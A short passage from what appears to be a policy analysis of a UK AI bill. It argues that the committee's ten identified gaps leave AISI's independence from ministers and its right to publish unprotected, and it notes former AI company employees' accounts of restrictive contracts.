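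None of the ten gaps the committee identified concerns AISI's independence from ministers. The tenth covers whistleblowers, but the evidence SCL describes came from former employees of AI companies, who spoke of restrictive contracts and financial pressure to stay silent. A legal right of access would give AISI more to report, but no right to publish it. Unless the bill also protected AISI's reports, ministers could still withhold the evidence the new regulator needed to act.
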